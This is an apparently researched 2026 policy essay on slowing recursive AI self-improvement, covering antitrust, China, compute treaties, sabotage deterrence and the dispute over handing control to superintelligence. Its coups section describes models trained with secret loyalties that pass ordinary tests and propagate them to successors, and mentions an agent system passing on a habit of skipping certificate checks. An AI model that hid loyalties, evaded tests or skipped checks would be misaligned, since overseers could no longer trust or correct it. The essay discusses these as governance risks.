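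In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein points out that the word "China" never appears in Anthropic's analysis. According to Outlook Business, the AI researcher Gary Marcus told people to see Anthropic's proposal as rhetoric ahead of its share sale, about an option the company didn't plan to take. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, thought the proposal was less far-fetched than it would have seemed even recently.

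In late July, employees of the leading companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) reports 1,224 signatures. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and Fortune (2026) called their wording careful and slightly vague. Some went further individually. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming intelligence explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and said survival depended on coordinating to slow down.

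The letter is easier to defend than a slowdown, because detection tools would be useful under almost any later agreement. Fist, Khan and colleagues make this case in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They aren't sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, but they want the government to speed up work on verification and prepare for diplomacy now, because pacing will be impossible later without that preparation. If automated research then crossed a danger threshold, they would favor giving companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

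In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier whose pace everyone wants to control. METR's wide range for Anthropic's acceleration supports him. If a treaty had limited acceleration to a factor of two, Anthropic could have claimed to comply, and a rival could have used the same evidence to accuse it of cheating. A limit on something inspectors can count, such as chips or days of waiting, would avoid that dispute, but it would track the danger less closely.

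Amodei's September essay, which had the most support from other executives, proposed three steps. Companies would first let outside evaluators work inside them, which each company can do alone. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common limits, and finally their governments would try to bring in China. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that the second step could include capability checkpoints. For example, a model that could exploit software vulnerabilities at a certain success rate would have to pass specified alignment tests before anyone developed it further. Companies could also agree to limit training compute or the use of AI to improve AI.

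Amodei also thinks a company can influence its rivals without an agreement, through what he calls a race to the top. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices drew them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the game, this raises the payoff for being careful alone. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi), Mowshowitz accepts that the effect is usually good, but objects that Anthropic also races towards superintelligence to stay influential, which encourages others to race too. The method also works best for practices that would hurt a rival less than losing a few good researchers, and a long pause would hurt it far more.

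### Competition law

An agreement among AI companies to slow down might violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, but they treat a few kinds as illegal whatever the justification. Agreements to restrict output are the standard example. A joint pause is similar in form because competitors would agree to stop developing and releasing products.

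Even a court that weighed benefits and harms might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In 1978, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would make engineering dangerous. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be kinder to AI companies, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had no part in any transaction. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits by state attorneys general, who don't have to follow federal policy.

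Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. It notifies the other developers, who also pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit to the scheme. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the risk is small because there is no agreement. A formal contract among the companies would be the riskiest. Each company could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would be easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market.

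Felstead observes that commitments, notification duties, verification and consequences for defection would make a pause work, but would also prove in court that competitors had made an agreement. The two-company game requires detection and penalties, yet under present law, companies that added them would risk legal penalties for cooperating on safety.

The game also explains why competition law is so strict. If "careful" meant charging a high price and "rush" meant undercutting, the same numbers would describe two shops that could fix prices. The law tries to keep both shops undercutting, at 4 each, because their customers benefit. The argument for an exception is that when AI companies rush, people outside the industry lose as well. Nobody can tell whether that is true from the companies' payoffs, and the companies are poorly placed to judge it.

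Companies could cooperate in less drastic ways. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists joint safety testing, information sharing and pooled resources, but says fear of competition authorities may deter even helpful cooperation. Holland & Knight notes that existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection, and suggests that a court would look more favourably on companies that invested jointly in safety research while each set its own development schedule. Joint research might produce better safety techniques, but companies would still be free to rush development.

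A law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies obeying a law aren't colluding. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Amodei has asked for government mediation or an antitrust waiver. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller companies have questioned a waiver because it could strengthen the largest companies.

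### The charge that a slowdown protects the leaders

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, says that companies that want to slow down can do so without anyone's approval. He sees their appeals to government as requests for protection from competition, according to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*. Aiden Gomez, the founder of Cohere, a smaller AI company, asks whether a few dominant Silicon Valley firms should set safety standards for the world.

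Sacks is right that a company can slow down alone, and OpenAI and Anthropic each did for a few weeks in the summer. But the game shows why a company might be willing to stay careful for years only if its rivals had to be careful too. Mark Zuckerberg has also suggested that the industry doesn't need a joint slowdown, citing Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security, as ETV Bharat reported in September. A delayed release is weak support for his view, because a company can still use an unreleased model in its own research.

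Anthropic accepted outside evaluators voluntarily and wants governments to require them at its competitors. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) calls this raising rivals' costs, since a rule that a company already follows becomes an advantage once others have to follow it. It also argues that Amodei never explained how he got from the attack on Hugging Face to his prediction that a similar swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that only wealthy companies could easily afford to comply.

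According to a reply from Anthropic's side, archived by The Code, the company tries to support rules that slow the leaders and help smaller competitors. California's SB 53, which Anthropic backed, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. Anthropic's preferred version of pacing would limit only the very best models and let everyone else catch up.

If governments wrote the rule that way, the leaders would lose some of their advantage, and the charge of protectionism would be much weaker. If governments instead required every developer to obtain a licence or pay for resident evaluators, the critics would have a strong case. Even a limit on the best models could help the leaders, because challengers would have to stop once they reached it, and the leaders would still have more customers and computing power. Gomez's complaint would also remain, since it concerns who writes the rules.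 But neither a commercial motive nor a flawed forecast shows that the danger is small.

### Whether China would take the lead

Donald Trump's main objection is that only China would win if America slowed down. He also called fear of AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

The best available estimates weaken his objection about China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind without the advantages of following closely. They train on the outputs of American models, adopt methods that American companies have already proven, and benefit from leaked or stolen research. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would also get less of this help.

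Limits on American companies' computing power or automated research would therefore reduce the United States' lead, but probably not eliminate it. Holding finished models back for longer might not reduce the lead at all, because Chinese companies would have fewer new models to copy. The article concludes that the United States could regulate without waiting for an agreement with China. That is plausible for a modest slowdown. If American companies went at half speed while Chinese companies continued at today's American pace, a lead of six and a half months would last 13 months, and somewhat longer if the Chinese companies also slowed.

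The New Indian Express objects that Amodei wants America to slow down while also widening its lead through chip controls and a crackdown on copying. This resembles the "Subversion" case in the model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to believe that a catastrophe would be worse, rather than when its chip supply falls. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins", by contrast, emphasizes the prize for winning, and a bigger prize leaves less room for any agreement both sides would keep.

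Chinese state media have rejected Amodei's plan. The Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. That accusation was easy to make because Amodei's essay includes chip controls.

### An agreement built on counting chips

Countries have usually limited only what they could observe. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. Amodei's model for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement is the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which capped missiles that satellites could count. Satellites can't measure a rate of self-improvement. The New Indian Express remarks that a data centre looks the same from outside whether it is training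 an AI's successor or answering questions about recipes.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, try to solve this with limits on computing power. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and their draft agreement would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. The United States and China would lead it and bring in other countries, through incentives or sanctions if necessary. The draft sorts training runs by the total number of calculations they use:

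| Total calculations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below $10^{22}$ | No approval needed |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above $10^{24}$ | Prohibited |

The ban would cover models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that used about $4 \times 10^{24}$ calculations. To enforce it, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and forbid anyone to keep the equivalent of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring inside the chips.

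Secret training would be slow under these limits. Sixteen H100s, running at half their peak speed with low-precision arithmetic, perform roughly $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ calculations per second, so they would need about two years to reach the prohibited level. Getting there much sooner would take hundreds or thousands of chips, which use a lot of electricity and are harder to hide. But the same 16 chips would pass the lower threshold in about a week, so small unapproved runs would be much harder to catch.

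Better algorithms would gradually weaken the limit. If efficiency tripled every year, as in Anthropic's example of normal progress, a permitted run after two years could achieve as much as one using nine times the compute at the start, which is more than DeepSeek-R1's training run used. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban some research on AI algorithms, drawing on how governments restrict research on nuclear and chemical weapons.

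The ban on research into improving AI is the hardest part to enforce against recursive self-improvement. Inspectors would first check whether chips were training new models or running existing ones. But AI agents do research by running existing models, so a company could use chips permitted for that purpose to look for prohibited improvements. To detect this, inspectors would have to examine what the agents were working on. The agents would still have to train something to test their ideas, but many tests could fit below the lower training threshold.

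Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up useful AI, end America's lead, risk exposing sensitive information and create some opportunities for authoritarian power. They think it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that the political will doesn't exist. They also insist that it must be global. They estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, while a deal between the two countries might gain a couple of years before someone else did.

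Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who advise the US government on AI risk, interviewed arms control negotiators and concluded that a treaty won't happen. In Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris rules out a treaty because the Senate would have to ratify it. The brothers instead expect an AI disaster with many deaths to push Trump and Xi into a direct deal. Jeremie warns that no one could confidently verify with today's technology whether China had stopped, so the presidents might agree to a pause that neither could check. That risk is the strongest practical reason to fund verification before anyone has decided to use it.

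### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a penalty that doesn't need a treaty or a court. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival making a bid for AI dominance would sabotage the project, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks on training runs to physical strikes on data centres. The rival would expect this and so wouldn't make the attempt. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they want states to communicate in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let others see more of what happens inside them.

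Mowshowitz doubts that the threat is credible enough. Each government would have to believe that superintelligence was close, that its rival believed it too, and that the rival would attack and either succeed or start a total war. North Korea bet correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop its nuclear weapons programme, and a bomb is much easier to recognise than a dangerous stage of AI research. He also thinks sabotage might delay a rival by only a few months, and would get harder as AI systems took over more of the work and error-checking.

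Advocates of deterrence also disagree about how openly to make threats. Hendrycks and colleagues want clear warnings, but when Shapira asked about preparing bombs for data centres that go rogue, Jeremie Harris answered that "certain things don't have to be said". A secret plan might work as an emergency measure, but it can't deter a government that doesn't know about it.

A mistake would also be far more dangerous under deterrence than under an agreement. A company wrongly accused by an inspector can appeal, but a state that attacks a rival's data centre because it misread the activity there may start a war. Deterrence is also aimed at stopping one state from getting far ahead. If both countries automated their research at about the same pace, they might have no reason to attack each other, and both could lose control of their systems. Sabotage could still help to enforce a limit, as the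 last resort against a country that ignored it, but the two governments would have to agree on the limit first.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in a statement the next day, according to The Express Tribune. The next exchange was due by November. Neither the channel nor the dialogue limits anyone's training or lets inspectors into a data centre.

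Trump hasn't since softened his position on a slowdown. On 29 September, he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. The same day, he and the heads of six American companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

The incident channel may still prove useful. The New Indian Express criticised Amodei for spending three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. Yet in the KU Leuven model, fear of a catastrophe stops the laggard from sprinting. If American officials used the channel to send a full technical account of an attack like the one on Hugging Face, their Chinese counterparts could judge the danger for themselves instead of relying on a competitor's word. But they would also learn something about how capable American models had become, and in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model that knowledge could make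 the race more dangerous.

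## Deciding who directs the process and on whose behalf

Suppose engineers solve alignment completely, so that every AI system follows its instructions, and so does every successor it helps build. People would still have to decide whose instructions those are, who may change them, and who benefits from the results.

### What alignment leaves open

The US military and Anthropic have already fought over who sets the instructions. In Persuasion's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, Ball recalls that the two signed a contract in June 2024 for using Claude in classified work. The contract restricted mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that find and kill people with no human involvement. The Trump administration expanded the contract in July 2025 and kept both limits. That autumn, an undersecretary at what is now the Department of War decided the terms were too onerous. Anthropic gave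 way on some other restrictions but not on these, and the department designated the company a supply chain risk, a label it usually reserves for firms like Huawei.

Better alignment wouldn't have settled this dispute. The department could fairly ask why a private company should decide what an elected government does with its weapons. Anthropic could ask why one official should be able to remove a limit on surveillance of the public by renegotiating a contract.

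Recursive self-improvement makes it more important who directs the process. If each system passes its instructions on intact, whoever writes them for the first generation also determines them for later ones, unless somebody has the power to step in. A method that preserves aims over twenty generations works equally well for good and bad aims.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, disputes the common view that people will either fail at alignment and lose everything, or succeed and let AI solve the rest. Some problems will arise before anyone has an aligned superintelligence to help solve them. Some solutions also have to come early, such as agreements to share power. Companies and countries might sign one while nobody knows who will win, but the winner would have much less reason to sign afterwards.

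The paper predicts that AI will compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. To show how this would strain decision-making, it imagines the last century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. At that speed, whoever already held executive authority would probably make most such decisions, with little time for anyone else to object.

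### How a small group could seize power

A coup fails if enough soldiers and officials refuse to take part, much as Barak's tax officials can refuse an unlawful order. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), another Forethought report, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check. They worry most about coups by heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

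The danger could begin with exclusive access to the strongest systems. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival when automated research makes it ten times as fast, while the rival's pace stays the same. Over the next six months, the company does work that would previously have taken five years, and its lead grows to five years. The lead would be smaller if the rival copied the company's methods or automated its own research. But even a much shorter lead might leave one group with the best tools for hacking and military planning.

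That group could then make the systems loyal to itself. A president or chief executive might do so openly, by insisting that AI systems obey the head of the organisation. Someone with access to training might do it secretly, by teaching a model to serve them while it passes every ordinary test. A model with a secret loyalty could also pass it on when it helps to train its successor, so whoever planted the loyalty would never need to alter the later models themselves. The Hyperagents system passed on its habit of skipping certificate checks in much the same way.

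Loyal AI systems could replace staff who might have refused an order. Suppose an illegal order needs the help of 50 people, each with an independent 5% chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to expose it. The chance that nobody refuses is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. If 50 copies of one model do the work instead, and the model also has a 5% chance of refusing, the copies will probably all decide the same way, so the order has about a 95% chance of being carried out. Real people influence each other, so the actual difference would be smaller. The copies' uniformity could also help prevent abuse, because a model that reliably refused illegal orders would refuse in all 50 posts.

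A seizure of power is much harder to reverse once the staff are gone, because a strike does little harm to a government that doesn't need workers. In 2023, OpenAI's employees were able to force the return of their chief executive because the company couldn't operate without them.

Nobody has carried out a coup like this. The plotters would need a long lead and some way to hold territory, and other armed states would have to fail to stop them. But because the argument relies on human ambition, it doesn't require AI systems to develop aims of their own, which is one of the most disputed premises in arguments about AI takeover.

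Forethought has proposed safeguards for different stages of this process. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties within and across those countries. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, and to audit models for secret loyalties.

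Whoever controls a model's training can remove its trained refusals. A developer would therefore also need a rule that no single person can change a model's instructions and that changes require approval from people who don't answer to the chief executive. Anthropic recommends roughly these controls for the whole industry but hasn't committed to adopting them on its own.

Altman accepts that AI could concentrate power dangerously even if it obeys people. In a September post, he warned that AI could go very badly if people lost control of the future to it, or if power became concentrated in a single person or company (described in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*). In their November essay for OpenAI, he and Brockman say that commercial competition helps prevent such a concentration. It does while several companies are at a similar stage, but competition might not last if one of them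 automated its research well before the others.

### Howard's objection

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, thinks Anthropic is creating the imbalance it should be trying to avoid. In June he proposed that the company with the top-ranked model must not use it for frontier AI research, and that everyone else should have access to it (reproduced in Willison, 2026). He says Anthropic does the opposite, using its best model for frontier research and threatening to sabotage others who try.

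The frontier could still advance under Howard's rule, though he says it would stop "by definition". Suppose the leader's model scores 100 and its rival's scores 95. The rival may use the leader's model to build one that scores 101, at which point the rival has to stop and the former leader may start again. Progress would probably be slower, and no company could use its own lead to get further ahead, so the rule would do more to limit inequality between companies than to limit speed. This suits Howard, who wants to open recursive self-improvement up to as many people as possible and doesn't want to slow it. He offers the rule only as a test of whether companies that call for a slowdown mean it.

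The main reply is that wide access also spreads dangerous capabilities. Ball told Wiblin that the use of AI in bioweapon research was "a real threat model, obviously". In his essay for OpenAI, he describes an urgent effort this autumn to fix serious flaws that frontier AI systems had found in the internet's core infrastructure. If everyone had received those systems on the same day, attackers could have started looking for the same flaws before anyone had repaired them.

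This reply supports a delay before general release, or filters on the most dangerous uses. It gives much less support to a company that keeps its best model for its own research indefinitely, because universities and rival developers could use the model through a monitored service without receiving a copy they could alter. Anthropic's 14-day wait would come closer to Howard's rule if outsiders could use the new model during the wait. But the company could withdraw this access, so it is a weaker check on power than several independent developers.

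### The dispute over handover

People could also lose control to the AI systems themselves, with the approval of those who built them. Ball uses the term "silent consensus" for the shared expectation that human primacy will end. He set out the idea in a lecture at Harvard on 22 October and then in his essay for OpenAI. Machines that cared about people might look after everyone, or a few people might hold extraordinary power over the rest. He fears that human primacy could end even if every decision along the way seemed wise.

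Some people who expect humans to hand control to AI don't want that to happen. According to Mills's *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026), Ball told Axios that this expectation is extremely common in AI safety circles, but that only some of those who hold it think a handover would be good. Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who didn't prefer rule by a benevolent AI but saw no other option after superintelligence, and feared extinction more. On Teslo's reading, the essayist Scott Alexander, by contrast, would rather let a godlike AI choose the direction for itself and humanity, if people had built one and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned.

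Nobody has a good count of how many people support handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community does. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she published her essay.

Supporters of putting machines in charge often start from self-driving cars. If statistics show that a car drives more safely than a person, insisting on a human driver leads to more deaths. The same could hold for surgery and disaster prevention, until keeping people in charge of anything important looks irresponsible. The argument is strong for driving because everyone agrees that crashes are bad and can count them, but it is much weaker for governing because people disagree about the goal. A passenger can also go back to driving, while a society that hands over government may be unable to take it back.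 Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* grants that machines might do better in many fields, but distinguishes individuals who hand over particular decisions from a tiny group that does so for everyone, permanently.

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) explains why a good record might not be enough. Legislatures already delegate power to experts, such as central bankers, but they can follow what the experts are doing and take the power back. A superintelligence could reverse this relationship, because it would understand the legislature far better than the legislature understood it. Rost also draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone has unchecked power to interfere in their lives, even if that power is never used. By this standard, a perfectly kind AI ruler would still dominate the people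 it ruled.

Rost tests a hypothetical superintelligent authority against six requirements, including accountability and the ability to correct it, and finds that it structurally fails four. He thinks better institutional design could fix two of these failures, but that new political theory is needed for the other two, which are that citizens couldn't follow the reasons for decisions and would be permanently outmatched. His test is strict, since he rejects a proposal that fails any one requirement and admits that existing expert bodies don't meet all six perfectly. Still, a supporter of handover would have to explain how people could contest a decision they couldn't understand.

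### Amodei's denial

On 25 November, Mills cited people familiar with internal discussions in reporting that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that people will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also cited a years-old company slide that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Obsolete attributes the slide to Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan and gives a fuller quotation, in which the phrase appears in brackets inside a question about the company's vision for a better world. The phrase could be a joke or a sincere hope, so it is weak evidence of company policy.

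Amodei called the charge "absurd". NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces the post, in which he compares government by AI with autocracy. People have defended autocrats for millennia by arguing that they decide faster or better, but he thinks self-determination matters more even when that is true. He also separates governing from tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug, which he is often happy for AI to do from start to finish.

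Most of the earlier remarks that Mills collected fit this distinction. In February, for example, Amodei said that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, but he has also said that people will often want to stay in charge even if they decide worse. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is harder to reconcile with the distinction, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, and he suggests a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values. Williams doesn't believe the denial and says that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Mowshowitz thinks the denial matches what Amodei has consistently said in public.

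The distinction between tasks and government is least useful for AI research itself. Building a better model is a task, like designing a drug, but the result may determine who or what holds power afterwards. In 2024, Amodei predicted that AI systems would lead research groups and give orders to people. He now says people may want limits on recursive self-improvement, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* points out that he didn't say what those limits should be.

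Amodei's rivals have similar problems. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that nobody should accept a handover of society to AI, and Altman has said much the same. But in 2017, Altman wrote that people could be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or could figure out how to merge with it, according to The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* reports that Amodei called some of the industry's talk about human agency "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He has a point, since OpenAI and Meta also sell products that automate whole tasks.

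### Whether anyone has an alternative

Jan Leike has also rejected the silent consensus, according to Mowshowitz. This is compatible with Leike's plan to have AI do the harder part of alignment research, but only if people can still check and overrule the results. Mowshowitz also reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, has warned about handover. Apollo wants companies to tell the government how much of the AI development loop they have automated, so that officials can see a handover coming. Those reports would help officials decide when to act, but they would still need an alternative to handover.

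Mowshowitz says that no company has a plan. Every proposal he has seen either leads to something worse than handing control to AI or would quickly fall apart. He thinks executives talk vaguely about democracy because they hope that people and wiser AI systems will work out the details later. The only plan he considers no more doomed than handover is not to build superintelligence. He also criticizes Barak's idea of using AI to restrain AI, which would need a cap on progress.

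OpenAI's November essay is an attempt at such a cap. Altman and Brockman want limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could rise as safety methods improve. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. To pass each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient, starting with evidence that people could still monitor the model. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

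$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave the $i$-th word before seeing it. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a better model has a lower score. Perplexity is a practical measure because companies could all calculate it on the same hidden text. But language models already predict text better than people do, so perplexity can't show how far a model's judgment exceeds a person's. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at a task without improving its predictions. OpenAI accepts that thresholds would also need other tests.

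Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, called OpenAI's principles a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is fair for now, since Altman and Brockman name no level at which anyone must stop. The principles could become a limit if someone other than the developer chose the levels and judged the evidence. Altman says that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI may become, but he does not say how it would decide.

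Ball's own remedies could concentrate power in a different way. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a hostile account of his lecture, reports that he would consider restricting information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. The article objects that this could create a monopoly that is run with the government and presumably includes his employer. Even if these measures kept AI systems from ruling people, they might give the state an unrivalled means of doing so.

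### What democratic control could mean

Almost everyone in the handover dispute appeals to democracy, but they mean different things by it. The mildest proposal is to ask the public what the systems should value. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 Americans help revise the written principles that guide Claude. Obsolete calls such exercises dressed-up market research, because the company decides whether to use the answers and never asks whether it should build the system. In February, Amodei said that representative governments might one day contribute to those principles, but that legislatures were too slow to do so now.

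He has also suggested joint oversight by several democratic governments. He told CBS in September that one government could abuse the technology as easily as one company could. A single leader would find it harder to take control of a group of governments, but he expects the group to take years to set up, and he wouldn't commit to handing over the company. If AI develops as fast as he predicts, joint oversight could start after the decisions it was meant to govern have already been made.

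A more demanding version would let the public decide whether to allow recursive self-improvement at all, through a citizens' assembly or a national referendum. Obsolete mentions both as examples in a question to Amodei about whether any public would choose to allow it. Voters couldn't assess each training run, but they wouldn't need to if they decided in advance how much risk to accept and which decisions people must always keep, and left experts to apply the answers. Members of an assembly can spend weeks questioning witnesses, while a referendum gives everyone a vote. Either would need legal force, because companies could otherwise treat the result as advice.

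A national vote would also leave out most of the people affected. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) reports that Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, complains that about six people are deciding the future of eight billion without their consent. If American voters made the choice instead, more than 95% of the world's population would still have no say. A global referendum is hardly practical, but countries could at least agree that no government may use AI to disable the courts and elections through which its citizens could later change course.

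### What the public has consented to

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it would be done safely and controllably. According to Rost, the statement has more than 133,000 signatories. It doesn't define buy-in, so it's unclear whether a poll, an election or a referendum would count, and in which countries.

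The institute released the statement with a survey of 2,000 American adults, 64% of whom said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure combines people who want proof first with people who want a permanent ban, and the institute was campaigning for a prohibition. Gallup's *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025), based on more than 3,000 American adults, found that 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if these slowed development. However, few people object to "safety" in a survey question, and this one did not specify how much slower development would be.

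Both surveys covered only the United States and predate the incidents and the handover dispute of 2026. They are good evidence that most Americans want AI development to meet safety conditions, but poor evidence about who should direct recursive self-improvement. Williams says that handover is extremely unpopular with the public. That seems likely, but people's answers could depend heavily on what they think they would get in return. Altman has said that a cure for cancer is "a terrible sales pitch" if it means giving up all agency and control over the future. A pollster could put that trade to a random sample in several countries, with a second version in which people keep control and wait ten years longer for the cure.

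## Assigning responsibility among companies, auditors, governments and the public

Even if voters agreed on how much risk to accept, somebody would have to inspect the companies on their behalf, judge the evidence and order a halt. Companies, outside auditors, governments and the public could each do part of this work. Five criteria help compare them: access to information, technical competence, speed, independence from the people who profit, and legitimate authority to decide for everyone else. Companies do well on the first three and badly on the last two, while governments are roughly the opposite.

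### Who does the work now

Companies perform most of the control tasks themselves, and few outsiders can make them do more.

| Task | Who performs it today | Who can compel it |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the speedup | Companies; METR, at Anthropic's invitation | Nobody in full; California can demand summaries of internal risk |
| Set a limit | Each company, for itself | California can make large developers publish thresholds and keep to them, but can't choose the level |
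| Check the successor | The company's safety staff and testers it invites | The European Commission, for models on the EU market; Illinois, through auditors, from 2028 |
| Stop | The company's managers | A court, if a government sues and wins; the Commission, for sales in the EU |
| Bind others | Nobody | Congress, for American companies; governments acting together, for the rest |
| Choose who directs | Founders, executives and boards | Legislatures, though none has passed a law on it |

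The gap in measurement weakens everything below it in the table. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, found that companies don't systematically report how much of their research they have automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of each model's improvement comes from AI-produced ideas. The October paper recommends policies meant to work well whether or not AI development speeds up sharply. Compulsory reporting of those three figures would qualify, because officials would want them under almost any forecast.

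Sarma and colleagues also treat AI research agents as a security problem. An agent working inside a company has an insider's access to its code, data and models, so an attacker who took control of the agent could subtly influence the systems it helps to build, even if the company released nothing.

### What the law reaches in December 2026

Bodkin and colleagues point out that rules tied to public release miss the risks of automated research, because a company may use a model to build the next one without ever selling the first. It therefore matters whether each law or scheme covers internal use and whether it gives someone the power to order a stop.

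| Law or scheme | Status | Covers models used only internally? | Can it order a stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; the Commission can enforce its rules on general-purpose models | Mostly not | Yes, for a model on the EU market |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Partly, during development | No; signatories promise to stop if they judge the risk unacceptable |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes | No dedicated power |
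| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Yes | No dedicated power |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; main duties start in 2028 | Yes, if the use is significant | No dedicated power |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Bills, as written in 2025 | Not specifically | No |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Yes, during training | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | Federal task force | It can study them | No |

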